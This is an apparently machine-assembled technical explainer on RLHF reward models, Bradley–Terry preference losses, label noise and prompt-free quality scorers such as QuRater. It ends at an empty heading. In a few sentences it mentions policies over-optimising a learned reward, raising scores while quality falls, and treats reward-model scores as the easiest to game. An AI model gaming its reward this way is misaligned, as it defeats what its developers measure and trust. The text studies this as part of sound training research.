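# Reward models in RLHF and learned quality scorers that leave out the user's input

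## Preference data, reward models and quality scorers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when most people can recognise a good answer but nobody can write a formula for one. People compare several answers to the same request and choose the better ones. A second network, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any answer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly.

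The prompt, or user input, x, is the request or conversation that a response, y, answers. The policy is the language model being trained; in reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule that turns a situation into an action. A reward model, r(x, y), gives a response a single number, given its prompt. A quality scorer, s(y), gives a single number to a text, image or recording with no prompt or user involved. The text may be an encyclopedia article or an old forum post. Both kinds of network learn from pairwise preferences, which are judgements by a person or a model that one of two items is better.

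### Why compare instead of grade

People who mark answers out of ten do not share a scale. One grader's 7 is another's 5, and the same grader's marks may drift over an afternoon. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of tasks in which single scores were often much noisier than single comparisons. Comparisons also avoid the calibration problems caused by graders who habitually mark too high or too low.

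Researchers outside AI have long used comparative judgement, a method often associated with the psychologist Thurstone. Assessors choose between two items at a time, and a statistical model turns their choices into a score for each item. *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, a meta-analysis, mentions students' writing, cold-brew coffee and spacecraft images among the things researchers have scored this way. The most common model is Bradley–Terry, which reward models and quality scorers also use. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores.

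Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, chose comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. In their tests on simulated robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons worked much better than one trained on the true scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, also found in early trials that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when they had to grade text with a number.

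A small test found a similar pattern when a language model did the judging. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, ranked ten documents by writing style and had GPT-3.5-turbo, a now old OpenAI model, judge the same ten. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones), was 0.79 when the model compared pairs and 0.61 when it graded each document from 1 to 10.

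Comparisons also have drawbacks. Two accurate grades contain more information than one comparison, since anyone who has the grades can work out which item won. Comparing is therefore better only if it is sufficiently less noisy than grading, a condition that *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* derives. Placing every item also takes many more judgements with comparisons than with grades. And a single choice doesn't record how the items differ. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* cites earlier work that found 15 separate categories relevant to the quality of an argument, all of which a rater has to combine into one choice.

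People also disagree fairly often when they compare texts. Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four texts, compared with 25% for random picks. They agreed with the hired labellers less often, 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on the sentiment of a passage. A reward model learns from data of roughly this quality.

### Why a network stands in for the people

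In reinforcement learning, a policy produces an output, gets a reward and adjusts its parameters slightly, often repeating this hundreds of thousands of times or more. Christiano and colleagues considered it impractical for people to provide the reward at every step when a system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they collected a limited number of human comparisons, fitted a network to them, and used the network's output as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

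The gap is just as wide for text. Ziegler and colleagues used between 5,000 and 60,000 human comparisons per task, while each training run needed rewards for 2 million responses. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair of video clips. At that speed, 2 million judgements would take about 1,700 to 2,800 hours, and reading an article with its summaries takes longer than watching two clips of a second or two. Training would also have to wait for people to judge each batch.

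Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, since both supply the rewards. A video game's environment is fixed, whereas developers fit a reward model to preference data, which makes it a proxy for what people want. Optimising a policy too far against this proxy can raise its score while the quality of its answers falls (over-optimisation).

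### The RLHF pipeline

InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3, is the standard example of the whole sequence. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts. This gives a model that already follows instructions fairly well. It serves as the starting point for the policy and also as the reference model, the fixed copy from which the policy must not stray too far.
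2. The reward model. On a set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking breaks up into pairs, so nine responses with no ties yield 36 pairwise preferences. The team fitted a network of 6 billion parameters to these pairs. It takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number.
3. Optimisation of the policy. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The team ran 256,000 of these rounds on about 31,000 distinct prompts, with no human labels at all. A KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy's output distribution diverges from the reference model's, holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned.

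Developers can then gather comparisons on the new policy's responses, refit the reward model and optimise again. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons came from models whose only fine-tuning was supervised. Even so, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Before the method was applied to language, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots, based on people's choices between short video clips. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, they trained a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function existed. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied preference rewards to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. It learned to continue stories in a given style from 5,000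 comparisons, but when trained to summarise, it copied whole sentences from the source, and the team called it a "smart copier". In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) also worked on summaries, but they used bigger models, trained and monitored their labellers much more closely, and released 64,832 comparisons. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the same method from summaries to nearly anything that OpenAI's customers typed in.

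### Scoring a text that answers nobody

Suppose someone wants to sort millions of web pages by educational value. Almost anyone can tell that a page explaining step by step why the moon has phases teaches more than a shop's list of phone cases, even without knowing what a visitor to either page was looking for. A quality scorer is a network fitted to enough of these comparisons that it can score every page, including those nobody compared.

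Wettig and colleagues built QuRater, a learned quality scorer, to choose text for training new language models. Its four criteria are writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. A language model, rather than people, made the comparisons used to train it. Wettig and colleagues note that this training parallels the training of reward models in RLHF "without conditioning the models on user input".

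Quality scorers leave out the user's input because a page in a training corpus usually has no prompt attached. Their scores also have a different purpose from the rewards in RLHF, which push a model towards answers that people prefer. Wettig and colleagues intend QuRater's ratings to identify data from which a model can learn general skills and knowledge of the world.

But the same text can also serve as a response. If a user asks which case fits a certain phone, the shop's list is the better response and the explanation of the moon is useless, however educational it is. A reward model can reverse the ranking of the two texts for this question because the question, x, is one of its inputs, while a scorer of the form s(y) must give each text the same score whatever the question.

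### What the user asked, and who the user is

"Conditioning on the user" can mean that the scorer takes account of what the user asked or of who the user is. If a user asks what to do about a high fever, the question alone is enough to rule out an off-topic answer. But the best answer could be a list of drug doses or plain advice to call a doctor, depending on whether the user is a nurse or a worried parent.

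An ordinary reward model, r(x, y), takes only a prompt x and a response y, so facts about the user are included only if the prompt contains them ("my baby is two months old"). The labels have the same limitation. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT judged responses to other people's prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that what a labeller inferred from a prompt may differ from what its writer meant. They also say that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and the researchers.

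That group had about 40 contractors, who agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. To test how much the reward model depended on particular labellers, the team split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on labellers in the training groups and 69.6% on those left out. The drop is small, but OpenAI had hired and screened all the labellers in the same way, so the result is weak evidence of how well the scores would suit a wider public.

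Some researchers do give the reward model information about the person. *E-GenRM* (2026), a paper on shopping agents, cites one example, P-GenRM, a personalised reward model presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference. Personalisation is a separate problem from handling the prompt, and a scorer that handles one well may not handle the other. What follows is mainly about what the user asked.

### Where scalar reward models stand in 2026

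A scalar reward model, which returns only a number, is now one of several sources of reward. When a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code or verifying a proof, developers have good reason to use the program. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises making a task checkable whenever possible, because a program returns the same score every time, uses almost no compute, and has fewer flaws that a policy can exploit than a learned approximation does.

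Language models can judge some responses that programs cannot check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes judging with a rubric, where the model scores a response on a list of explicit criteria and the scores are combined into one reward. Other judges, known as generative reward models, produce the reward by writing text. It is unsettled how they compare with scalar reward models. Lambert's book reports that they perform worse than scalar models on reward-model benchmarks, while *RRC* (2026) argues that rewards built from their rankings let a policy improve further than scalar scores do.

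*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recent training recipe from Amazon, uses three sources of reward. Reinforcement learning starts with reasoning and code, using checkable rewards, and a rubric-based judge scores instruction following. A scalar reward model comes last and scores open-ended quality, which no program can verify. The team puts it last because it considers this score the easiest to game and wants the policy to spend the least time optimizing for it. The team also kept instruction-following prompts out of this stage because the reward model could not reliably detect whether a response met complicated constraints. The stage raised the policy's win rate on creative-writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%, as judged by another language model.

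*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) studies the choice of prompts separately from the choice of reward, in experiments on small open models. The choice between a verifier and a reward model made little difference for maths and code. On open-ended tasks, gains from the verifier levelled off regardless of the prompts, and further improvement required a reward model.

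## Training a reward model from pairwise preferences

To build a training example, developers sample several responses to one prompt and collect preferences between them. The responses can all come from one language model, since random sampling produces different text each time, or from several sources. Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, various baselines and the people who wrote the original posts. Each judgement is recorded as the prompt x, the chosen response and the rejected response. Because both responses answer the same prompt, the data contains no comparisons across prompts.

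Preference datasets differ in how they handle responses of similar quality. Ouyang and colleagues let labellers rank responses as tied, but dropped the tied pairs before training. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an Nvidia dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) removed the option of a tie to discourage annotators from staying neutral. Annotators chose among six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, or marked both responses as invalid. Three to five people judged most pairs.

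### From text to a single number

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token. Its last layer turns a hidden state into a score for every possible next token. Ouyang and colleagues removed that layer and put in a projection that gives one number:

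r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h is the hidden state at the last token, and w is a list of weights of the same length, trained along with the rest of the network.

Developers join the prompt x and the response into one text, with the prompt first. Most language models process text from left to right, so only the last token, often a special end-of-text marker, has a hidden state that can depend on the whole prompt and response. Lambert describes the default design as a linear layer that turns this hidden state into a score. To compare two responses, developers run the same network on x followed by A and on x followed by B, then subtract one score from the other. The design does not force the score to depend on x, and a network can fit many pairs from the responses alone.

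Apart from the output layer, a reward model's weights usually come from a model that can already handle the task. Stiennon and colleagues started from their supervised summariser and added a linear layer with random weights. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results whether they started from the original GPT-3 or from a fine-tuned version. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but their training was less stable and they made reinforcement learning require much more compute.

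Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters and found that doubling model size raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the data raised it by about 1.1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that reward models in use range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

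The network's output becomes a prediction through the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Each response has a positive strength, and the chance that it wins a comparison is its share of the two strengths. If the strength is exp(r), the exponential of the score, then

P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(x, A)) leaves only the difference between the scores:

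P(A preferred to B | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ is the logistic (sigmoid) function, which turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to 0.5, large positive numbers to values near 1, and large negative numbers to values near 0. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same model on a different scale, where a score difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

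Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. That is the same as minimising the average negative logarithm of their probabilities, so the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

This is ordinary binary cross-entropy. Write Δ for r(x, A) − r(x, B), and let the label t be 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if the annotator chose B. Binary cross-entropy is

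L = −t log σ(Δ) − (1 − t) log(1 − σ(Δ))

and since 1 − σ(Δ) equals σ(−Δ), either value of t gives back the loss above. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

The gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights, is simple. The derivative of L with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − t, the predicted probability minus the label. If Δ now stands for the chosen score minus the rejected one, the gradient with respect to the network's weights θ is

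∇L = −(1 − σ(Δ)) · [∇r(x, chosen) − ∇r(x, rejected)]

A step against this gradient raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one. The size of the step depends on 1 − σ(Δ), the probability the model assigned to the rejected response being preferred.

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.69. The loss is 0.37 and the gradient weight is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the probability would be 0.31, the loss 1.17 and the weight 0.69. The weight is 0.5 when the scores are equal and rises towards 1 as the model's error gets worse, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* is mistaken when it describes the gradient as largest for pairs with similar scores.

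Wrong labels therefore strongly influence training. If a model rightly scores one response 3 points above another but the annotator clicked the wrong button, that pair gets a weight of 0.95, compared with 0.05 if the label were right.

The loss also never reaches zero when the labels are 0 and 1. Once a model orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further, so continued training keeps widening the gaps between scores.

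A soft label, a value of t between 0 and 1, removes this incentive. If four out of five annotators prefer A, t is 0.8. The derivative of the loss, σ(Δ) − 0.8, is then zero at Δ = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39. The loss has its minimum there, 0.50, and a larger difference raises it. Five separate records, four for A and one for B, have the same minimum because averaging their losses gives the same expression.

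The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. The added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, in which case it is called a prompt offset. Developers fix the zero point afterwards. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that their labellers' answers averaged 0, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with human-written summaries. The scale is also arbitrary. On one benchmark, the scores from Wang and colleagues' best model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65.

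### Turning rankings into pairs

A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or up to 36 per prompt for InstructGPT. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training pairs too closely and doing worse on new ones. Each response in a nine-way ranking appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on it eight times in that pass.

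Their solution was to keep all the comparisons from one prompt together in the same batch and average their losses:

L = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] · Σ log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), summed over the pairs for that prompt

All the pairs then contribute to one update of the weights. Overfitting stopped, and accuracy on held-out comparisons was much better. Training also took less compute, since the network scores each of the nine responses only once. Lambert mentions that the averaging also keeps prompts with many responses from dominating the loss just because they produce more pairs.

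Even so, Ouyang and colleagues made only one pass through the data. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but extra passes quickly led to overfitting. Lambert reports that a single pass is still most common. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses the plain Bradley–Terry loss to train a reward model with 72 billion parameters, and one pass worked better there than longer training.

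The loss can also use a whole ranking at once. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking of K responses as a series of choices, first the best of all K, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, the chance of picking a response is proportional to exp(r). For three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. With two responses, the model is the same as Bradley–Terry. According to Lambert, the developers of the early open models Starling 7B and 34B used a loss of this kind.

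### Using how much better one response is

A plain comparison doesn't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one. Many datasets also record the strength of each preference, and developers have changed the loss in several ways to use this information.

Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin m from the score difference, and tried margins from 3 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better". Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the whole loss by the preference strength, which has the same effect as repeating the strong preferences in the data. Other teams turn the strength into a soft label, such as 0.95 for the strongest grade and 0.65 for the weakest. The table applies each loss to the earlier example, with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, and assumes the annotator gave the strongest grade.

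| Variant | Loss, with Δ = chosen − rejected | Value at Δ = 0.8 | Gradient weight | Best Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(Δ) | 0.37 | 0.31 | no limit |
| Margin of 3 | −log σ(Δ − 3) | 2.31 | 0.90 | no limit |
| Scaled by 3 | −3 log σ(Δ) | 1.11 | 0.93 | no limit |
| Soft label of 0.95 | −0.95 log σ(Δ) − 0.05 log σ(−Δ) | 0.41 | 0.26 | 2.94 |

At this point the margin and the scaling both roughly triple the gradient, but their effects differ once the model scores the preferred response well above the other. At a difference of 3, the margin loss still has a gradient weight of 0.5, while the scaled loss has a weight of 0.14. The soft label gives a slightly smaller gradient than the plain loss, and its gradient reaches zero at a difference of 2.94.

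A reward model can also be trained by regression, without comparisons. Annotators rate each response separately, and the network learns to predict the rating by minimising the squared error, (r(x, y) − rating)². Its scores keep the meaning of the rating scale. On Wang and colleagues' scale from 0 to 4, a prediction near 4 means "perfectly helpful" whatever the other responses were, so a developer can discard everything below a fixed threshold, which Bradley–Terry scores don't allow.

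Wang and colleagues wanted a fair comparison between reward models trained on ratings and those trained on pairwise preferences. They knew of no public dataset that had, for the same responses, ratings collected for the first method and comparisons collected for the second. HelpSteer2 already had ratings, so they released comparisons for it. Converting ratings into preferences had worked poorly in their early experiments, possibly because annotators often prefer one of two responses with equal ratings. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

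They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with each loss on 6,766 comparison pairs. They then tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the better response scores higher, averaged over four categories.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
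| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then plain Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then Bradley–Terry with margin | 93.0 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

For the last row, the team extended the change in weights from the regression model to the final model by about half. The resulting model ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard on 1 October 2024, ahead of more than 140 other reward models.

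The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch differ by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance with fewer than 3,000 test pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information annotators gave. The combined models did better still, but they learned from both the ratings and the comparisons, so the gain may come from the extra data rather than from combining the losses. Plain Bradley–Terry beat regression on reasoning, 97.9 to 95.8, but lost on the hardest chat comparisons, 80.3 to 84.2.

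Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that the margins, multipliers and soft labels are all arbitrary numbers, since nobody knows whether "much better" should count for twice or three times as much as "slightly better". Their alternative, ordinal regression, divides the range of possible score differences into intervals, one for each grade, and learns the boundaries from the data together with the reward model. A small difference falls into "about equal", a larger one into "slightly better", and so on. The loss is the negative log probability of the grade that the annotator gave. In the version that worked best, the boundaries are symmetric, so a strong preference for A over B corresponds to the same range of score differences as a strong preference for B over A, with the sign reversed.

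The symmetric loss was tested against the three modified Bradley–Terry losses on two datasets, three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks. It had the best overall score in 7 of the 12 combinations. This is a good result, but less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. On one base model, soft labels scored 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with 76.8% for the symmetric loss.

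The gap between the ordinal loss and the plain loss looks larger. With Llama-3.1-8B, the plain loss led to 433 errors on RewardBench and the ordinal loss to 282. When the plain model was wrong, it scored the worse response 3.8 points higher on average, compared with 0.5 for the ordinal model. But Afsharrad and colleagues trained every model for eight passes over the data. Plain Bradley–Terry models tend to overfit after one pass, and long training spreads their scores further apart, so a shorter run might have narrowed the gaps in both error count and score margin. The experiment also didn't include a model trained by regression on ratings, so it adds no evidence on that half of Wang and colleagues' comparison.

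None of these variants has become standard. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because, according to Lambert, the team saw diminishing improvements from it after scaling up.

### When no set of scores fits the preferences

In the Bradley–Terry model, preferences on some pairs constrain the predictions for others. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time, and B to C 80% of the time. Each figure implies a score difference of 1.39, so A must score 2.77 above C, and the model predicts that people prefer A to C 94% of the time. Real people may prefer A only 80% of the time, or even prefer C, if they judge different pairs on different qualities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists related limitations: the model doesn't allow ties, assumes that the other available responses don't affect the preference between two, and reduces qualities such as safety and helpfulness to one number.

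Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what training finds when the assumption is false. Let ω be the true probability that people prefer A to B for a given prompt. The expected loss on this pair is the soft-label loss with t = ω, and it splits into two parts:

expected loss = H(ω) + KL(ω ‖ σ(Δ))

H(ω) is the entropy of the preference, which measures how divided people are and does not depend on the scores. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probability is from the true one, and is zero only when the two are equal. Training minimises the average divergence over the dataset, weighted by how often each pair occurs. With a flexible enough model and enough data, it finds Bradley–Terry scores that match the true preferences if such scores exist, and otherwise finds those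 with the smallest average divergence.

Even the best-fitting scores can predict preferences quite inaccurately. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 80% of the time, and the dataset contains the three pairs equally often. The best-fitting scores rank the responses correctly but predict 73%, 73% and 87%. If the dataset hardly ever compares A with C, the predictions move to about 80%, 80% and 94%, so the scores depend on which comparisons the developers collected as well as on what people prefer. If the pairs are equally common but two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C and two-thirds C to A, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

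Pukdee and colleagues confirmed the result on artificial data, with 16 items and up to 131,072 comparisons. They built one set of preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry model and another that violated it but had the same closest Bradley–Terry fit. Training approached the same scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points on the first set but only to 6.6 on the second. More data would not remove most of the error that remained on the second set.

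They also give a condition that guarantees a perfect fit: for each prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are statistically independent. This holds, for example, if one generator writes the good responses and another writes the bad ones without reference to them. The score then has a concrete meaning,

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

where p₊ is how often a response occurs among the chosen ones and p₋ how often it occurs among the rejected ones. Developers sometimes create pairs by editing a bad response into a good one. Each chosen response then depends on its own rejected one, which is a warning that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit.

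In theory, scores are easier to learn when the margins between the true scores are wide, so that small errors don't reverse the order, and when the data has good connectivity, which is roughly how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter in the test. To test this on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter model, separately on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and tested each version on pairs from UltraFeedback. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82.2% accuracy. SHP, which had the best connectivity but the smallest margins, gave 78.4%, and two datasets centred on safety, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, gave 74.8% and 74.0%. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity, and another reward model supplied the test labels. Still, the result fits the simpler point that a reward model does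 best on the kind of comparison it learned from.

### Why disagreement limits accuracy

When annotators disagree about a pair, a reward model can't match all of them. If 80% prefer A, a model that picks A will match a randomly chosen annotator 80% of the time, and no model can do better. The highest possible accuracy is therefore the majority's share averaged over all pairs.

The agreement rate between annotators puts bounds on this ceiling. On a pair that splits annotators 80–20, a perfect model matches a random annotator 80% of the time, but two random annotators agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The two rates are equal when annotators are unanimous or evenly split. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If they were interchangeable, the ceiling was between 72.6%, when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and about 84%, when every pair is equally contested.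 The reward model's 72.4% accuracy on labellers from its training groups could therefore be close to the best possible or more than ten points below it.

The ceiling also depends on which pairs the test contains. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model on summaries of news articles, it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, and labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. Another test paired summaries with versions that labellers had improved with small edits. Other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time.

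Some disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, and random mistakes do less damage than consistent ones. Suppose annotators click the wrong button 10% of the time. A pair on which people split 80–20 then appears in the data as 74–26, and the best-fitting score difference falls from 1.39 to 1.05. The order stays right as long as fewer than half the clicks are wrong, though developers need more data to recover it. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of their training labels with random ones, their ordinal model did as well on RewardBench as it had with clean labels. But if annotators consistently favour the longer answer, the reward model learns to treat length as part of quality, and more labels of the same kind only reinforce the error.

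Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely between datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool for detecting probable labelling errors, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The highest figures can't be rates of random error. If 48% of SHP's labels were reversed at random, a model could learn almost nothing from them, but Pukdee and colleagues reached 78.4% on a different dataset after training on 10,000 SHP pairs. Many of the flagged labels are probably close calls, or judgements that the tool's own model couldn't predict.

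Low accuracy also does not prove that a model has reached the limit of what the data allows. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on HH-RLHF. From the text alone, none reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The best model reached 0.84 when they added four features: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. These features all come from the same prompts and responses, so the text-only models must have missed useful information in the text.

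*Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that annotators often disagree because they have different perspectives rather than because someone made an error, and that standard reward models still score one response well above the other on such pairs. This is partly because most datasets keep one hard label per pair. The label doesn't directly record that opinion was divided, and the loss pushes the two scores further apart with each pass over the data. Soft labels would preserve the split if several people judged each pair.

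Developers often remove the disagreement instead. Pan and colleagues trained on only a fraction of the data, leaving out the labels that conflicted most with those of similar texts. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, discarded the 10% of pairs on which those three were still far apart, then dropped the 22% with an average near zero. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of that rise follows automatically from deleting the disagreements. The remaining labels are cleaner, but the reward model is trained on fewer close or divisive comparisons, and filtering can remove minority opinions along with misclicks.

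## Training a quality scorer without the user's input

Whoever builds a quality scorer for web pages must first decide what "better" means, because two pages can't be judged, as two answers can, by how well they answer the same question. Wettig and colleagues gave the first full account of how to build such a scorer. Their scorer, QuRater, learned from a language model's comparisons on four criteria and then rated a corpus of 260 billion tokens, one document at a time.

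### Writing the criteria

Wettig and colleagues wanted criteria that suit many kinds of text, depend on content more than on surface features, seldom lead to ties, and differ from one another. Their judge was GPT-3.5-turbo, because GPT-4 cost too much at this scale. It received two excerpts and had to name the one that:

- has "a more polished and beautiful writing style";
- contains more facts and trivia, with obscure facts counting for more than common knowledge;
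- has more educational value, for example through clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, or questions and answers;
- takes more expertise and prior knowledge to understand.

Small changes in wording shift the judge's choices. In early trials, "beautiful" steered the judge towards literary writing, "polished" towards academic writing, and "trivia" towards facts about niche topics and fictional worlds. Unlike a reward model's prompts, these four questions stay the same for every text, and QuRater never receives them as input, so they affect its scores only through the labels.

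The team asked about one criterion at a time because the answers got worse when a single request covered all four. The answers for different criteria were still correlated, at about 0.45 to 0.55 for most pairs. The lowest correlation, between expertise and writing style, was 0.29.

### Turning the judge's answers into labels

The texts came from SlimPajama, a public corpus of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. Wettig and colleagues formed 250,000 pairs from 500,000 documents. They drew 200,000 pairs at random from the whole corpus and 10,000 from within each of five specialist sources, such as Wikipedia and GitHub. Both excerpts in a pair had the same length, at most 512 tokens. With longer texts, the judge tended to favor the text in a certain position, regardless of content.

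Short excerpts reduced this positional bias but did not remove it, and neither did an instruction to ignore the order. The team therefore showed each pair in both orders and collected 20 answers for each criterion. The label, p, is the share of answers that favour text B. If 18 of the 20 favour B, p is 0.9. If the judge always picks the first text, A wins in one order and B in the other, so p is 0.5.

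A label near 0.5 can mean that the texts are equally good or that the judge chose by position. Wettig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs with a confidence margin, |2p − 1|, of at least 0.5, so p had to be at least 0.75 or at most 0.25. Between 67% and 75% of the pairs passed, depending on the criterion. Only 27% passed for the writing style of GitHub files, which left QuRater with much less training data there. The judgements cost $2,820 in total.

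### The scorer and its loss

QuRater starts from Sheared-Llama-1.3B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that other researchers had cut down to 1.3 billion parameters. Where a reward model has one linear output layer, QuRater has four, called heads, one for each criterion:

sₖ(y) = wₖ · h(y), for k = 1 to 4

One run of the network gives all four ratings. Four separate networks, each trained on one criterion, were slightly less accurate.

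For one criterion and one pair, the loss is

L = −p log σ(s(B) − s(A)) − (1 − p) log σ(s(A) − s(B))

When p is 1, this becomes −log σ(s(B) − s(A)), which is the plain reward-model loss with x removed.

| | Typical reward model | QuRater |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference | r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) | s(B) − s(A) |
| Label | 1 for the chosen response | p, at least 0.75 or at most 0.25 |
| Texts in a pair | Responses to the same prompt | Mostly random documents |
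| Judge | Usually people | GPT-3.5-turbo |
| Basis for the choice | How well each response suits the prompt | One fixed criterion |

Because the labels are soft, training keeps pushing two scores apart only when all 20 answers agree. The filter also removes every pair the judge found equal, so QuRater has no training labels that directly indicate that two texts deserve similar scores.

Random pairing links texts from across the corpus, so QuRater's scores have no equivalent of the prompt offset. Adding a constant to the scores leaves the loss unchanged only if every document gets the same constant. Random pairing also spreads training over many texts, with each document in only one pair, which may be why QuRater, unlike InstructGPT's reward model, could train on its data twice.

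Documents are often longer than the excerpts QuRater was trained on, so the team cut each document into segments of up to 512 tokens, scored each segment, and averaged the scores in proportion to segment length. If the first 512 tokens of a 1,000-token document score 2.0 and the other 488 score −1.0, the document gets (512 × 2.0 − 488 × 1.0) / 1,000, or about 0.54. Since the network processes each segment alone, the average can't reflect how well the segments fit together, including whether one contradicts another.

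### What 93% accuracy measures

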